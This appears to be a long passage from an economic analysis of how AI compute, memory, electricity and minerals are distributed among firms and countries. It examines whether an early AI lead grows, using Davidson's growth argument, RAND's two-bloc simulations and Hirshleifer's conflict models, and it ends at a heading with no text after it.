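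Together these five developers used about 6.1 million chips, or 31 percent of the 20 million that designers had sold by the end of 2025. Their share of chips in use was higher, because new chips take time to install after delivery. If installation takes three months, about 16 million chips were running, and the share is 38 percent. If it takes six months, only 12 million were running, and the share is 51 percent. Two figures for "global compute" are therefore comparable only if both count chips sold or both count chips in use.

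Where chips are located is a separate question from who owns them. *The Compute Coalition*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026), reports that the United States hosted nearly three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters in May 2025. This is close to the hyperscalers' 71 percent only by coincidence, because American companies own data centres in other countries and many American data centres belong to other companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* doesn't record where the chips are, so nobody can use it to work out how much compute the US government could order companies to switch off.

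More recent sales suggest that the hyperscalers' share may have stopped rising. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter ending in October 2026, up 110 percent in a year. Tom's Hardware reports that sales to hyperscale customers made up $60.1 billion of that and grew by 71 percent, while sales to smaller cloud companies, industry and other businesses grew by 195 percent. These growth rates imply that the hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's data-centre sales fell from about 69 to 56 percent.

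A large share of a young market can shrink quickly, because most of the stock is new each year. Suppose the world's compute triples again and the hyperscalers, which start with 71 percent of it, take 56 percent of everything added. For every 100 units at the start, the world adds 200, and the hyperscalers get 112. They then own 183 out of 300, or 61 percent. The real fall would be smaller, and there may be none, because Google and Amazon also install chips of their own design that don't appear in Nvidia's sales.

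### Electricity and refined minerals

Much less is public about who uses the electricity. OpenAI is the only leading AI developer that has disclosed its power capacity over several years. It had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Outsiders have to estimate other developers' capacity from chip counts. These estimates can easily be off by a factor of two, because cooling, networking and other equipment roughly double the power needed for the chips alone.

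The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* cites an International Energy Agency forecast that data centres' electricity use could more than double by 2030, with the United States and China expected to account for 80 percent of the increase. This would raise the two countries' combined share of the total only if that share started below 80 percent. To use invented numbers, if total use doubled from 100 to 200 units and the two countries accounted for 80 of the added units, a starting share of 70 percent would rise to 75 percent, but a starting share of 85 percent would fall to 82.5 percent.

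Refined minerals need the most careful definition. The Council on Foreign Relations says China dominates the global market for the critical minerals that go into Nvidia's chips, but "critical minerals" covers many metals with different suppliers. A useful figure would cover one metal at one stage of production, such as tonnes of refined gallium by country in 2020 and 2025. A country can mine a large amount of a metal without refining any, so its share of mining is a poor guide to its share of refining.

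In the rest of the supply chain, too, the country where a supplier is based can differ from the country where the work happens. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026), a University of Cambridge study, divides the AI supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, from helium to chip design and data-centre capacity. It records which elements each country takes part in, either because a supplier has its headquarters there or because the work happens there. Swiss companies supply nine elements, but Switzerland hosts production of only one. Vietnamese companies supply one element, but work on four takes place in Vietnam, including chip assembly and testing.

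A headquarters lets a government regulate a company and tax its profits, and a factory lets it tax, inspect or close the site. Liu and Turobov caution that neither on its own establishes government control. Their counts also don't measure market share. Several firms that supply the same element count as one position for their country, so a country with a small firm scores the same as a country with a near-monopoly. The mapping is most useful for finding inputs that people overlook. Across the 117 policy documents that Liu and Turobov reviewed, about a third of all references to the supply chain concern four elements, and a third of the 137 elements are never mentioned.

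### The memory shortage

The contract price of a common DRAM chip for computers rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 by September 2026, according to figures in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. The immediate cause was demand from AI data centres, which exceeded what manufacturers could produce. Manufacturers gave priority to the types of memory that AI servers use, which left less for everything else.

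Supply barely responded in the first year. The research firm Counterpoint estimates that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 4.69 times as high as a year earlier, while the amount of memory shipped rose by only about 4 percent. This implies that the average price was about four and a half times as high. Samsung, SK Hynix and the American manufacturer Micron earned very large scarcity rents and made record profits.

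The largest buyers responded by reserving future output. *Samsung signs five-year memory deals as chip shortage stretches to 2028* (Wang, 2026) reported that in July 2026 Samsung had five-year agreements with five leading data-centre customers and was close to signing five more. Nvidia's commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion in the spring to $279 billion in the summer and $390 billion by late October. Tom's Hardware attributes the last increase mainly to multiyear memory contracts.

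The highest figure for the share of the world's memory covered by these deals comes from the headline of Han (2026), *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals*. However, Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix bet on long-term contracts* describes 70 percent as Samsung's target for 2030. It also reports that SK Hynix plans to sell more than half of its 2027 and 2028 output under long-term contracts, and Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* reports that the company has already signed contracts for that much. It is therefore safer to say that the deals cover more than half of SK Hynix's output for those two years than that they cover 70 percent of the world's memory.

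Buyers without long-term contracts lost out. *Memory shortages deepen as suppliers turn to long-term contracts* (Han, 2026) describes higher prices and longer waits spreading to industrial systems and consumer devices. Phone and PC shipments fell by about 20 percent. Memory prices may not explain the whole fall, but TrendForce finds that phone and computer makers can absorb little more of the extra cost. Long-term contracts now limit the price of nearly half of the DRAM purchased, so other buyers pay the full increase.

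Contracts can leave those other buyers with less even when total output grows and nobody seizes a factory or bans a sale. Suppose, with invented numbers, that factories make 100 units, of which AI companies take 60 and phone and PC makers take 40. The next year output rises to 104, but AI companies have reserved 70. Phone and PC makers are left with 34, or 15 percent less, and they bid up the price until enough of them drop out.

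The same contracts may also end the shortage sooner. A manufacturer that knows it can sell its output for five years risks less by building a factory, and Nvidia has indicated it could pay suppliers in advance to speed up expansion. But the wait is long. One $13 billion SK Hynix plant is not due to start production until 2030.

Forecasts of when the shortage will end differ by several years. SK Hynix expects demand to exceed supply until 2030, and Micron expects an even tighter market in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026. The bank BNP Paribas expects supply and demand to approach balance by the middle of 2027, a year earlier than it previously forecast. The manufacturers know their order books best, but they are selling long-term contracts, and a customer who fears a long shortage will commit to buying more. Prices for flash memory, which stores data when the power is off, may already have peaked.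 The benchmark price stopped rising in October after 21 months of increases, and TrendForce expects supply to grow by up to 30 percent in 2027 and contract prices to begin falling.

If DRAM prices also fall, a large reserved share will be worth much less than it is now. A buyer with a fixed price would be paying more than the market price, and Korea JoongAng Daily notes that breaking the contract and paying the penalty could then be cheaper. A contract for half a factory's 2028 output gives the buyer leverage only while other buyers can't get memory elsewhere.

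### The contest for grid connections

Data centres compete with other users for electricity, and even more for the right to connect to the grid. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy built a financial model of data centres to find out why. In this model, opening a typical 100-megawatt American data centre one year late costs its owner more than $500 million over the life of the centre, or more than 5 percent of the centre's total value. Doubling the price of electricity would cost less. Removing the usual state tax incentives would cost about 60 percent as much as the delay, and moderate tariffs on servers about a third as much. Most of the money in a data centre goes into computing equipment that costs about the same everywhere, so differences in land and labour costs matter little.

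The companies should therefore be willing to pay at least double the normal American electricity price to start a year earlier. Others can lose out as a result of this competition for power. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* reports that limited electricity capacity has contributed to delays in building homes in parts of London where data centres want the same connections.

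A rough calculation suggests that housebuilders could afford to match what data centres would pay for an earlier power connection. A data centre that loses $500 million from a year's delay to 100 megawatts loses $5 million per megawatt. Epoch AI equates 1.9 gigawatts with the use of about 1.5 million American homes, or nearly 800 homes per megawatt. To match the data centre, a builder would therefore have to pay about $6,300 per home for a connection one year earlier, or about $19,000 if each home needs three times its average use at peak hours. A builder who finances a $400,000 home at 6 percent (both numbers are invented) would lose more than that, $24,000, from a year's delay. Where homes wait behind data centres, the cause may well be the order of the queue or the rules for connection rather than the price.

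Regulators have begun to change those rules. Ireland's energy regulator adopted a new connection policy for data centres because their growing demand affected the security of the electricity system. Ohio introduced tariffs that put more of the financial risk of new infrastructure on large users, so households are less likely to pay for power lines that a data centre ends up not needing. In Georgia, the utility responded on the supply side, linking data centre growth to new power generation and to keeping coal and gas plants available. Some American state governments have instead resisted the construction of new data centres.

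These decisions can quickly change which countries hold AI's infrastructure. The United States and the United Arab Emirates rank highest in Carnegie's list of places to build, largely because major projects there move fastest. A one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. If India shortened its timeline by a year, it would rise from fifth to second. The American share of installed compute therefore depends partly on how fast the country's utilities and permitting offices work, which makes it less secure than ownership of a mineral deposit or a patent.

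## Testing whether an early lead grows or fades

A lead grows only if being ahead makes the leader grow faster than its rivals. If two economies both grow by 3 percent a year, the ratio of their sizes stays the same. If the smaller one can copy what the larger one had to invent, it may grow faster, and then the lead fades.

### Growth that speeds up with size

Tom Davidson of Forethought argues that a larger economy would grow faster. Today an economy can't use its output to make more workers at will, but it could with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he takes to cover physical as well as mental work. More output would pay for more labour, which would produce more output, and growth would become superexponential. He concedes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

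His illustration uses the equation

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t),

where Y0 is output at the start, t is the number of years and k is a constant. Under this equation an economy's growth rate is always k times its current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that k is 0.01 and that two economies start at sizes 2 and 1.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
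|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 45 | 20 | 1.82 | 11 |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 |

The formula gives the larger economy infinite output in year 50, so the formula must become inaccurate before then. Others could catch up once the leader reached the limits of technology, unless the leader had used its lead to claim resources in space.

The gap grows slowly at first. Over the first 25 years, the larger economy's share of the total rises only from 67 to 75 percent, a change that a statistician could easily attribute to ordinary causes. Davidson adds that output would eventually have to double every couple of years for one country to end up with nearly everything. He finds it plausible that advanced technology could eventually double output in weeks.

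### Four objections to outgrowing the world

The example leaves out trade. Countries that trade extensively grow more like a single economy, so the size of the trading bloc matters more than the size of each country. Suppose the economy of size 2 competes with three economies of size 1. All three fall behind if they grow separately, but if they form a bloc of size 3, their combined output is six times that of the size-2 economy by year 30.

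Davidson accepts this, and concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. The United States produces about a quarter, and together with its allies already produces more than half. He thinks a lead in AI could take the United States alone past half, because Britain's share of the world economy rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and a similar rise would put the United States at about 70 percent. The eightfold rise has to apply to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3, or 73 percent of the total, because eight times a quarter would be twice the world economy.

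No country is self-sufficient, either. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that chip factories need, and without trade, the United States would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could make more chips. Davidson replies that a sudden break might cut every country's output by two-thirds, but a country that had produced more than half of world output would still do so. The leading country could also separate gradually, or threaten to leave to get terms that preserve its lead. And if output doubles every year, an economy recovers from a two-thirds loss in under two years.

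This reply has two weaknesses. First, the growth rate in Davidson's equation is proportional to size, so a country that loses two-thirds of its output also loses two-thirds of its growth rate. The larger economy in the table would fall from 20 to 6.7 in year 45 and would need ten years to get back to 20. Second, the two sides need not lose the same share of their output. If a country that produces 60 of the world's 100 units of output leaves and loses two-thirds of its output, it has 20 units left. The other countries start with 40 and can still trade with one another and with ASML. They would be the larger bloc unless they lost at least half of their output.

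Davidson finds technological diffusion the hardest objection to answer. During the twentieth century, Japan and China grew much faster than the United States because they could adopt existing technologies. AI advances can spread too. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, it published a graph showing that performance improved with more computing time per answer, and he thinks the announcement alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. When a company sells access to its AI, customers can train their own models on its output, and foreign buyers can reverse-engineer the chips and robots they purchase.

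To stop this, a government would have to forbid many of its own companies' most profitable sales. It would make the country poorer in order to raise its share of the world economy, and many Americans would object to treating other democracies this way. Davidson thinks a government is most likely to try this if a small group has seized power in a coup, or if the United States and its allies want to outgrow authoritarian rivals.

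The location of factories makes the effort even harder. Most of the world's workers and machines are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by directing production abroad. In Davidson's example, American AI tells workers in a German factory how to build better robots. If several AI companies compete for the contract, the German owners may keep most of the gain, whereas a monopolist could take most of it. Either way, the robots and the next generation they build start out in Germany.

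Diffusion could also fail without anyone blocking it, if the frontier moves faster than rivals can copy. Suppose a rival needs two years to copy a product. If the technology doubles in performance every ten years, the leader's latest version will be 15 percent better than the copy by the time the copy is ready. If it doubles every six months, the latest version will be 16 times as good. Rivals with strong AI would copy faster too, so whether they catch up depends largely on whether they can buy or build AI close to the leader's.

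The last objection is that a bloc outgrowing everyone else would set a precedent for its own members to split. Imagine 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresee this may prefer not to form the first bloc. Davidson answers that some would take the risk, as coup plotters do, and that AI might help members of the bloc make promises they can't later break. He puts more weight on two other answers: a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and a single country's government could stop half of its economy from leaving. The answer about governments doesn't apply to a coalition of countries, which he thinks is the most likely to attempt this.

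### A company with nine months

Diffusion would be less of a problem for a company than for a government, because refusing sales that help rivals is easier than forbidding them. But the company would lack physical capital, such as factories and machines. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of it, which would take a company 400 years to buy at $1 trillion a year.

Davidson supposes that a company with a monopoly on the best AI has acquired $1 trillion of capital that can build more of itself and has nine months before a competitor catches up. If the capital doubles every month, the company would have $512 trillion by then, more than everyone else combined.

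The result depends almost entirely on how quickly the capital doubles. If it doubled every two months, the company would have about $23 trillion after nine months, and if it doubled once a year, $1.7 trillion. Starting with ten times as much capital would reduce the number of doublings needed by only a little over three. Davidson estimates that physical capital would double about once a year just after AGI arrives, and he originally bet against the company for that reason. He later added that the time should be counted from when AI has finished a burst of improving its own software. By then, more capable AI might design industry that grows faster, so he now finds the scenario more plausible.

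### Why AI companies might grow larger

*AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (Wei Dai, 2019) gives a different reason for a lead to grow. Many industries already favour large firms, because fixed costs are high or a product is more useful when more people use it. Firms stop growing when coordination becomes too expensive. Ten employees form 45 pairs who might misunderstand or work against each other, and a hundred form 4,950. Managers also have to monitor people whose interests differ from the company's.

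If every worker were a copy of an AGI that wanted what the chief executive wanted, most of these costs would disappear and the company could keep growing. Wei Dai expects that some countries may see this and put all their productive resources under one AGI, which would let them outcompete countries that refuse.

The argument implies that the best size for a firm might increase, but not that any particular firm or country would win. If ten countries have similar AGI, all ten can reorganise. Size may also have disadvantages unrelated to conflicting interests. A million copies of one system can all make the same mistake, and a single organisation may try fewer ideas than a thousand separate ones. So this effect probably adds to a large lead in AI but does little without one.

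Today's AI companies have economies of scale because they can spread fixed costs over many customers. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, divide the companies' costs into a large fixed cost for training a general model, a smaller fixed cost for adapting it to each use, and a low cost for each answer. As an invented example, if training costs $1 billion and serving a customer costs $10 a year, the average first-year cost per customer is $110 with 10 million customers and $20 with 100 million. The same model can also write code and plan holidays, so a company that serves one market can enter others cheaply.

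Spending on computing for leading models grew about threefold a year for 15 years, according to research that Korinek and Vipra cite. If that continued and the number of customers grew more slowly, fewer and fewer companies could pay to develop a leading model. In November 2024, however, Korinek and Vipra described a fiercely competitive market in which prices barely covered the cost of producing answers. Such prices leave little to pay for training, so companies can charge them only while investors fund the next model. The market could therefore still become concentrated later.

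### RAND's two blocs

RAND's 2026 model sets diffusion against feedback. It follows a leader and a follower through gaps in technology quality (Δx), in deployment, meaning how widely each bloc uses AI in production (Δz), in hardware (Δh) and in income (Δy). Each gap is a difference in natural logarithms: 0 means parity, 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. Three equations give the yearly changes:

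Change in Δx = φ + λxΔx + βΔz

Change in Δz = ξ + ρΔx + λzΔz − τ(Δz − Δh)

Change in Δh = ψ + μΔy + λhΔh

The terms φ, ξ and ψ (phi, xi and psi) represent the leader's head start, which lasts between 3 and 24 months and then fades. Each λ (lambda) determines how fast a gap would grow or shrink by itself. When λ is negative, copying and catch-up investment close the gap. At −0.14, for example, half of the gap disappears in about five years. A positive λx means that better AI speeds up AI research enough for the technology gap to keep widening by itself.

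The other letters describe how the gaps affect one another. β (beta) measures how much the leader learns about building AI from using it widely, ρ (rho) measures how much improving AI increases its use, and μ (mu) measures how much extra income goes into hardware. The term with τ (tau) slows deployment and applies only when the deployment gap is larger than the hardware gap. In that case, the leader learns only from the deployment its hardware can support.

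Suppose first that hardware is plentiful and both λx and λz are negative, so that either gap would close if the other didn't exist. The lead still grows if

β × ρ > λx × λz.

RAND calls this a development flywheel: use improves the technology, and better technology increases use, faster than diffusion closes the gaps.

If both lambdas are −0.2, the right side is 0.04. When β and ρ are both 0.9, the left side is 0.81 and the blocs diverge, with the gaps doubling about once a year. Because the gaps are logarithms, a twofold lead becomes fourfold after one doubling and sixteenfold after two. A leader that starts 10 percent ahead in both technology and deployment would have a hundred times the follower's income in about four and a half years, if investment kept pace. When β is 0.1 and ρ is 0.3, the left side is 0.03 and the blocs converge, but the gaps eventually take 26 years to halve, so a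 lead can still last for a generation.

A β of 0.9 is a very strong assumption. It means that a bloc using AI twice as widely as its rival would increase its technology lead by 87 percent in a year from that experience alone. With a β of 0.1, the increase would be about 7 percent.

Using AI that widely takes chips and electricity, so the flywheel soon runs into the hardware limit. A shortage of hardware slows the leader, but it can also protect the lead if the leader can afford to build more and the follower can't. When hardware is the limit and investment responds quickly, the lead grows if

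β × μ > λx × (λh + μ).

With β at 0.9 and λx and λh at −0.2, the condition holds once μ exceeds about 0.036. On RAND's scale, that is roughly an extra 3.6 percent of GDP invested in AI infrastructure each year. Global spending on cloud infrastructure in late 2025 was about 0.4 percent of world GDP, though it would be a larger share of the leading bloc's own economy. At 10 percent of GDP, a wartime effort and the top of RAND's range, the gaps double about every four and a half years. When hardware is plentiful, they double every year.

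### The simulations

Nobody knows the true values of these parameters, so RAND ran the model 4,000 times with random ones, simulating 20 years each time. Between 20 and 24 percent of runs converged, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded. Between 39 and 62 percent reached a hundredfold income gap. The leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower to open such a gap in 20 years.

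The length of the head start hardly affected whether a lead would grow, but it had more effect on how large the lead became within 20 years. With fast investment, 46 percent of runs reached the hundredfold gap after a three-month head start and 62 percent after a two-year one. Slow investment delayed the divergence but rarely prevented it.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96 percent included self-reinforcing AI progress (a positive λx). Reinvestment in hardware drove another 80, and the flywheel alone drove two. RAND gives the median time to reach that gap as about 10 years with self-reinforcing progress and 14.5 years without it. Some runs with self-reinforcing progress took only three years.

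RAND then let the follower respond once the leader's income was five times its own. One response, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's access to computing and slows its research, learning from use and investment in hardware. The other, "ecosystem containment", limits how widely the leader's AI spreads in other countries, for example through technical standards or government purchasing rules. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the response prevented a hundredfold gap.

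| AI progress | Response | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reinforcing | Full-stack denial | 3.0 | 6.2 | 11.5 |
| Self-reinforcing | Ecosystem containment | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Not self-reinforcing | Full-stack denial | 30.1 | 67.5 | 92.8 |
| Not self-reinforcing | Ecosystem containment | 9.6 | 14.5 | 19.3 |

Where strong denial failed to prevent the gap, it delayed it by about 1.3 years with self-reinforcing progress and 6.9 years without.

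The poor results against self-reinforcing progress are partly due to the small size of the policy RAND tested. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, but the random values of λx go as high as 0.5, so λx stays well above zero in most of these runs. The much better results in the other runs come from only about 80 cases.

RAND concludes that weak, early action works better than strong, late action. This best fits the runs in which AI progress reinforces itself, where strong denial prevents about a quarter of hundredfold gaps if it starts early and far fewer if it starts late. In the other runs, strong denial works about equally well across the earlier starting points, and at a fivefold gap it prevents 93 percent of cases, compared with 30 percent for weaker denial. So strength may matter more than timing if AI progress doesn't reinforce itself.

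To deny the leader anything, a follower with a fifth of its income would need to control something the leader can't easily replace, such as a refined mineral. American controls on chip sales to China work in the opposite direction, since the country with more computing power is restricting the one with less. A follower might also use force, but the model doesn't include that.

### Why the shares are not probabilities

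RAND says its simulation results are not forecasts, so they do not mean that a hundredfold gap has about a 50 percent chance of happening. The results depend on how RAND chose the parameters. It drew λx evenly from the range −0.30 to 0.50, so λx is positive in about 62 percent of the runs, which means those runs assume self-reinforcing AI progress from the outset. Within RAND's ranges, a positive λx always makes the lead grow.

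About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λx (self-reinforcing progress), and 1,942 of these, or about 78 percent, reached the hundredfold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, 82 reached it, or about 5.5 percent, and more than half converged. Someone who gives self-reinforcing progress a 10 percent chance, but accepts everything else in the model, should therefore expect a hundredfold gap about 13 percent of the time (0.1 × 78 + 0.9 × 5.5) and convergence about half the time.

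The result also depends on the ranges chosen for β and ρ. RAND drew both evenly from 0 to 1 because no data on them exist. With both lambdas at −0.2, about 83 percent of draws satisfy the flywheel condition. A researcher who considered 0.2 a high value for both parameters, and drew them from 0 to 0.2 instead, would find that the flywheel never starts.

RAND bases its upper limit for λx on an estimate that better software doubles what a given amount of computing can do every six months. It assumes that automated research would make this four times as fast, that half of software progress matters for the wider economy, and that a quarter of the advantage survives copying. Together, these give about 0.5. But this calculation seems to fit φ better, the constant amount added to the leader's logarithmic lead each year, because that is the effect of research that runs four times as fast as a rival's.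 For λx to be positive, getting further ahead would have to speed up research again. A constant advantage can still produce an enormous gap if it lasts for many years, but the gap grows more slowly than it would with a positive λx and stops growing when the advantage ends.

The word "divergent" can also mislead, because the lead in a divergent run can be small. About 28 percent of all runs diverged without reaching the hundredfold gap, and in these the leader's income after 20 years was on average only 1.3 times the follower's. Counting these and the runs that converged, about half of all runs ended with a modest lead or none.

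Other simplifications probably make the results more extreme. The strength of diffusion in the model stays the same however large the gap becomes, although a follower has more to copy when it is further behind. RAND notes that if catch-up grew stronger as the gap widened, some gaps that grow endlessly in the model would instead become very large but stay finite. The model also has no third countries, so it leaves out the trading blocs in Davidson's first objection.

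### What copying has done so far

The ability to build strong AI models has spread quickly. When Korinek and Vipra drafted their paper in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had models that outperformed the original GPT-4 in a ranking where users compare two answers and choose the better one. xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding. Korinek and Vipra calculate that the top model would beat the fourth-ranked one only 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the two were equally good.

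Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were close behind. The formula behind the ranking implies that OpenAI's best model in November 2024 would have beaten Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 about 60 percent of the time. Llama 3.1 also scored higher than the original GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, so open-weight models took less than 20 months to pass it. The technology gap shrank in those years, as it would with a negative λx. These figures are about two years old, and the ranking changed so much in 14 months that we can't infer today's lag from them.

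A lag measured in months can stay the same while the gap in capability grows. Suppose open-weight models stay eight months behind the best models. If the best models double in some measure of capability every year, they are 1.6 times as capable as the open-weight models. If progress speeds up to a doubling every four months, they are four times as capable. RAND's Δx measures the gap in capability, so a steady lag would be weak evidence of convergence if AI progress were accelerating.

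The business lead lasted longer than the technical one. In November 2024 OpenAI still had far more users and revenue than its competitors, although their models were nearly as good. RAND draws a similar distinction for countries. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which appeared to match the best American models at a fraction of the cost, despite American export controls. But an efficient model doesn't give a country more data centres, or more companies that use AI. China's share of the world's AI chips was falling, so it may have been catching up in technology while falling further behind in hardware, and RAND's reinvestment loop depends on the hardware gap.

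### Whether AI research is speeding itself up

Nearly all of the hundredfold gaps in RAND's model involve a positive λx, so its sign matters more than anything else in the model. Faster AI progress alone doesn't show that λx is positive. If progress accelerates because companies buy more chips, AI may not have improved its own research at all. Korinek and Vipra report that the computing used to train leading models grew about 4.1-fold a year over 15 years. Software efficiency that doubles every six months grows fourfold a year, so computing and software contributed about equally.

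A better test is whether AI research gets more done with the same people and chips. A company may report that AI writes most of its code, but its research as a whole could still be only slightly faster. Suppose a research project spends half its time on writing code and half on waiting for experiments to finish. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the project runs only 1.8 times as fast. To get the fourfold speed-up that RAND assumes, AI would have to take over work that fills at least three-quarters of the project's time, even if it did that work instantly. Faster coding can't produce that speed-up where experiments have to wait for chips.

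Even if AI does speed up research, it would widen the lead only if it helped the leader more than its competitors. If a company sells access to the AI it uses for its own research, competitors can use it to speed up theirs. The whole field could then accelerate while the gap between the leader and everyone else kept shrinking. The warning sign would be that a company keeps its best research model to itself and competitors then take longer and longer to catch up.

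## Judging when taking a resource pays better than buying it

RAND's model leaves out force, and in Davidson's argument the leader simply outproduces everyone else. But a government that wants a mine or a power site can also take it. Whether that pays depends on the chance of success, the share of the value that survives the fighting, the cost of fighting and then holding the site, and what the government could have gained by buying:

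Gain from seizing = chance of success × share that survives × value − cost

Gain from buying = value − price

In an invented example, suppose a deposit is worth 100 to a government that has an 80 percent chance of seizing it, and the attempt costs 45 whether or not it succeeds. If half of the deposit's value survives the seizure, seizing yields 0.8 × 0.5 × 100 − 45, or −5. If automated equipment can keep the mine running after the local workers have fled, 90 percent of the value might survive, and seizing would then yield 27. Buying the deposit for 60 yields 40, which is more than seizing yields in either case.

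So buying can be better even when seizing is profitable. At this price it would be better even if the fighting did no damage, because seizing would then yield only 35. With 90 percent surviving, seizing is better if the price rises above 73 or the owner refuses to sell. A government that is shut out has to compare the 27 it would gain by seizing with what it could gain elsewhere. If another supplier offers it a gain of 30, it still has no reason to fight. Embargoes and exclusive contracts can therefore make force more attractive to the countries they exclude, but only to those that could win and have no good alternative.

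The possibility of a profitable seizure can change who gets what without any fighting. In the example, if only half of the deposit's value would survive a war, the government's threat to attack is not credible and the owner can ask for almost 100. If 90 percent would survive, the government can refuse to pay more than 73. The owner's 20 percent chance of keeping the deposit in a war is worth at most 20 to him, so both sides prefer any price between 20 and 73 to a war. More profitable conquest may therefore worsen the terms weak owners get before it causes more wars, though such deals can fail and lead to preventive war when one side fears that the other will be stronger later.

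People who make this calculation often forget to count the trade that a war would end. If the government also gains 30 from other trade with the same country, losing that trade turns the gain of 27 from seizing the resource into a loss of 3.

### Where the chance of success comes from

Economists estimate the chance of winning with a contest success function, a formula that turns each side's effort into its chance of winning. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, wrote the usual version, which Gordon Tullock had introduced to study lobbying, as

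p1/p2 = (C1/C2)^m.

C1 and C2 are the resources the two sides commit to the fight. p1 and p2 are their chances of winning, or their shares of the prize if they divide it. The exponent m measures decisiveness, or how strongly the outcome favours the larger force. A side with twice its opponent's forces has a 59 percent chance of winning when m is 0.5, 67 percent when m is 1 and 80 percent when m is 2. As m grows without limit, the larger force's chance of winning approaches 100 percent.

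The exponent m also determines whether a lead grows over repeated fights. Suppose the sides divide a prize in each round, and their winnings are their entire strength in the next. A 2:1 lead stays 2:1 when m is 1. When m is 2, it becomes 4:1 and then 16:1. When m is 0.5, it shrinks to 1.4:1 and then 1.2:1. Each round multiplies the logarithm of the ratio by m, so an m above 1 has the same effect as a positive λ in RAND's model.

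The lead changes much more slowly if the winnings only add to what each side already has. If the sides start with 200 and 100 units and divide a prize of 30, an m of 2 gives them 24 and 6. Their new totals are 224 and 106, so the ratio rises only from 2:1 to about 2.1:1. A high m therefore produces a runaway lead only if the prize is also large compared with what the sides already own.

Hirshleifer pointed out a flaw in the ratio formula. An unarmed side loses everything to an opponent with a single rifle, so it can never be best for both sides to stay unarmed. He proposed an alternative based on the difference between the two efforts:

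p1 = 1 / (1 + exp[k(C2 − C1)]),

where k does the job of m. An unarmed side now keeps part of the prize, as a country might if the victor can't find or extract everything. Hirshleifer thought that this version suited conflicts with refuges and poor information, and that the ratio version suited open battlefields where both sides know what they face.

In one of his examples, k is 0.04 and the prize is worth 100 to each side. Neither side gains by arming, and each keeps a share worth 50. In another, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The side that values it more spends about 66 on arms and takes 93 percent, and the other does not resist. If the prize were worth 400 to both, each would gain by arming against an unarmed rival, and the peace would end. So when AI makes a resource more valuable, the resource may change hands with little resistance if mainly the leading AI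 country can use it, but more countries have a reason to arm if everyone can.

### The paradox of power

The calculation of a growing lead assumes that both sides fight with everything they have. When they can choose how much to commit, the weaker side often puts a larger share of its resources into fighting. Hirshleifer used this in *The Paradox of Power* (1991) to explain why poorer or smaller contenders often gain ground on richer ones.

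As an example, two countries have 200 and 100 units of means (again invented numbers). Each divides its means between production and arms, and they then split their combined output according to the ratio formula, with m equal to 1. If either country puts 75 units into arms, the other's best response is also to put in 75. That is three-quarters of the poorer country's means but only three-eighths of the richer one's. Together they produce 150 units, half of what they could have produced without arming, and each gets 75, so the richer country loses its 2:1 lead.

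The poorer country fights harder because it gives up little output for a chance at a share of the total. The richer country widens its lead only if conflict is decisive enough. With these numbers, m must be above about 4.3 for it to end up more than twice as well off as the poorer one. When both sides had to put everything into fighting, any m above 1 widened the lead.

*Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 1998) tested the idea in 24 laboratory experiments with 279 people and found support for it. But the poorer side can catch up in this way only if it turns what it has into effective weapons. If the best weapons depend on AI models or chips that only the richer side has, more effort may not help.

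A side that is far behind may also give up. *The Economics of Power Consolidation* (Papazyan, 2025) uses the formula based on differences to model groups within one society that build up power over time. Extra power is worth most to a group that is closely matched with its opponents, so the groups furthest behind have the least reason to invest. In large enough societies, equality becomes unstable and a few groups end up with most of the power. The model doesn't cover wars between states, but it shows that the paradox depends on how the contest works.

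Decisiveness also affects whether rivals with no authority above them can coexist. In Hirshleifer's *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), coexistence lasts only if m is low enough and everyone's income is above the minimum needed to survive. But Hausken's *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production* (2006) finds that it can last even when m is above 1 if each side consists of individuals who would rather leave the fighting to others. Machines that follow orders don't free-ride in this way, so a country with automated forces would be closer to the single actor that Hirshleifer assumed. Automation could therefore make peace less stable even if it did not make battles more decisive.

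In these models, a strong side uses its advantage whenever it would gain by doing so, but people don't always do this. Sheremeta and his co-authors studied a contest in which two sides could agree to let a random draw decide the winner. In their model, nearly equal sides accept the draw, while a much stronger side prefers to fight. But in their experiment, the draw reduced conflict even between very unequal sides.

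### Why scarcity can make war more attractive

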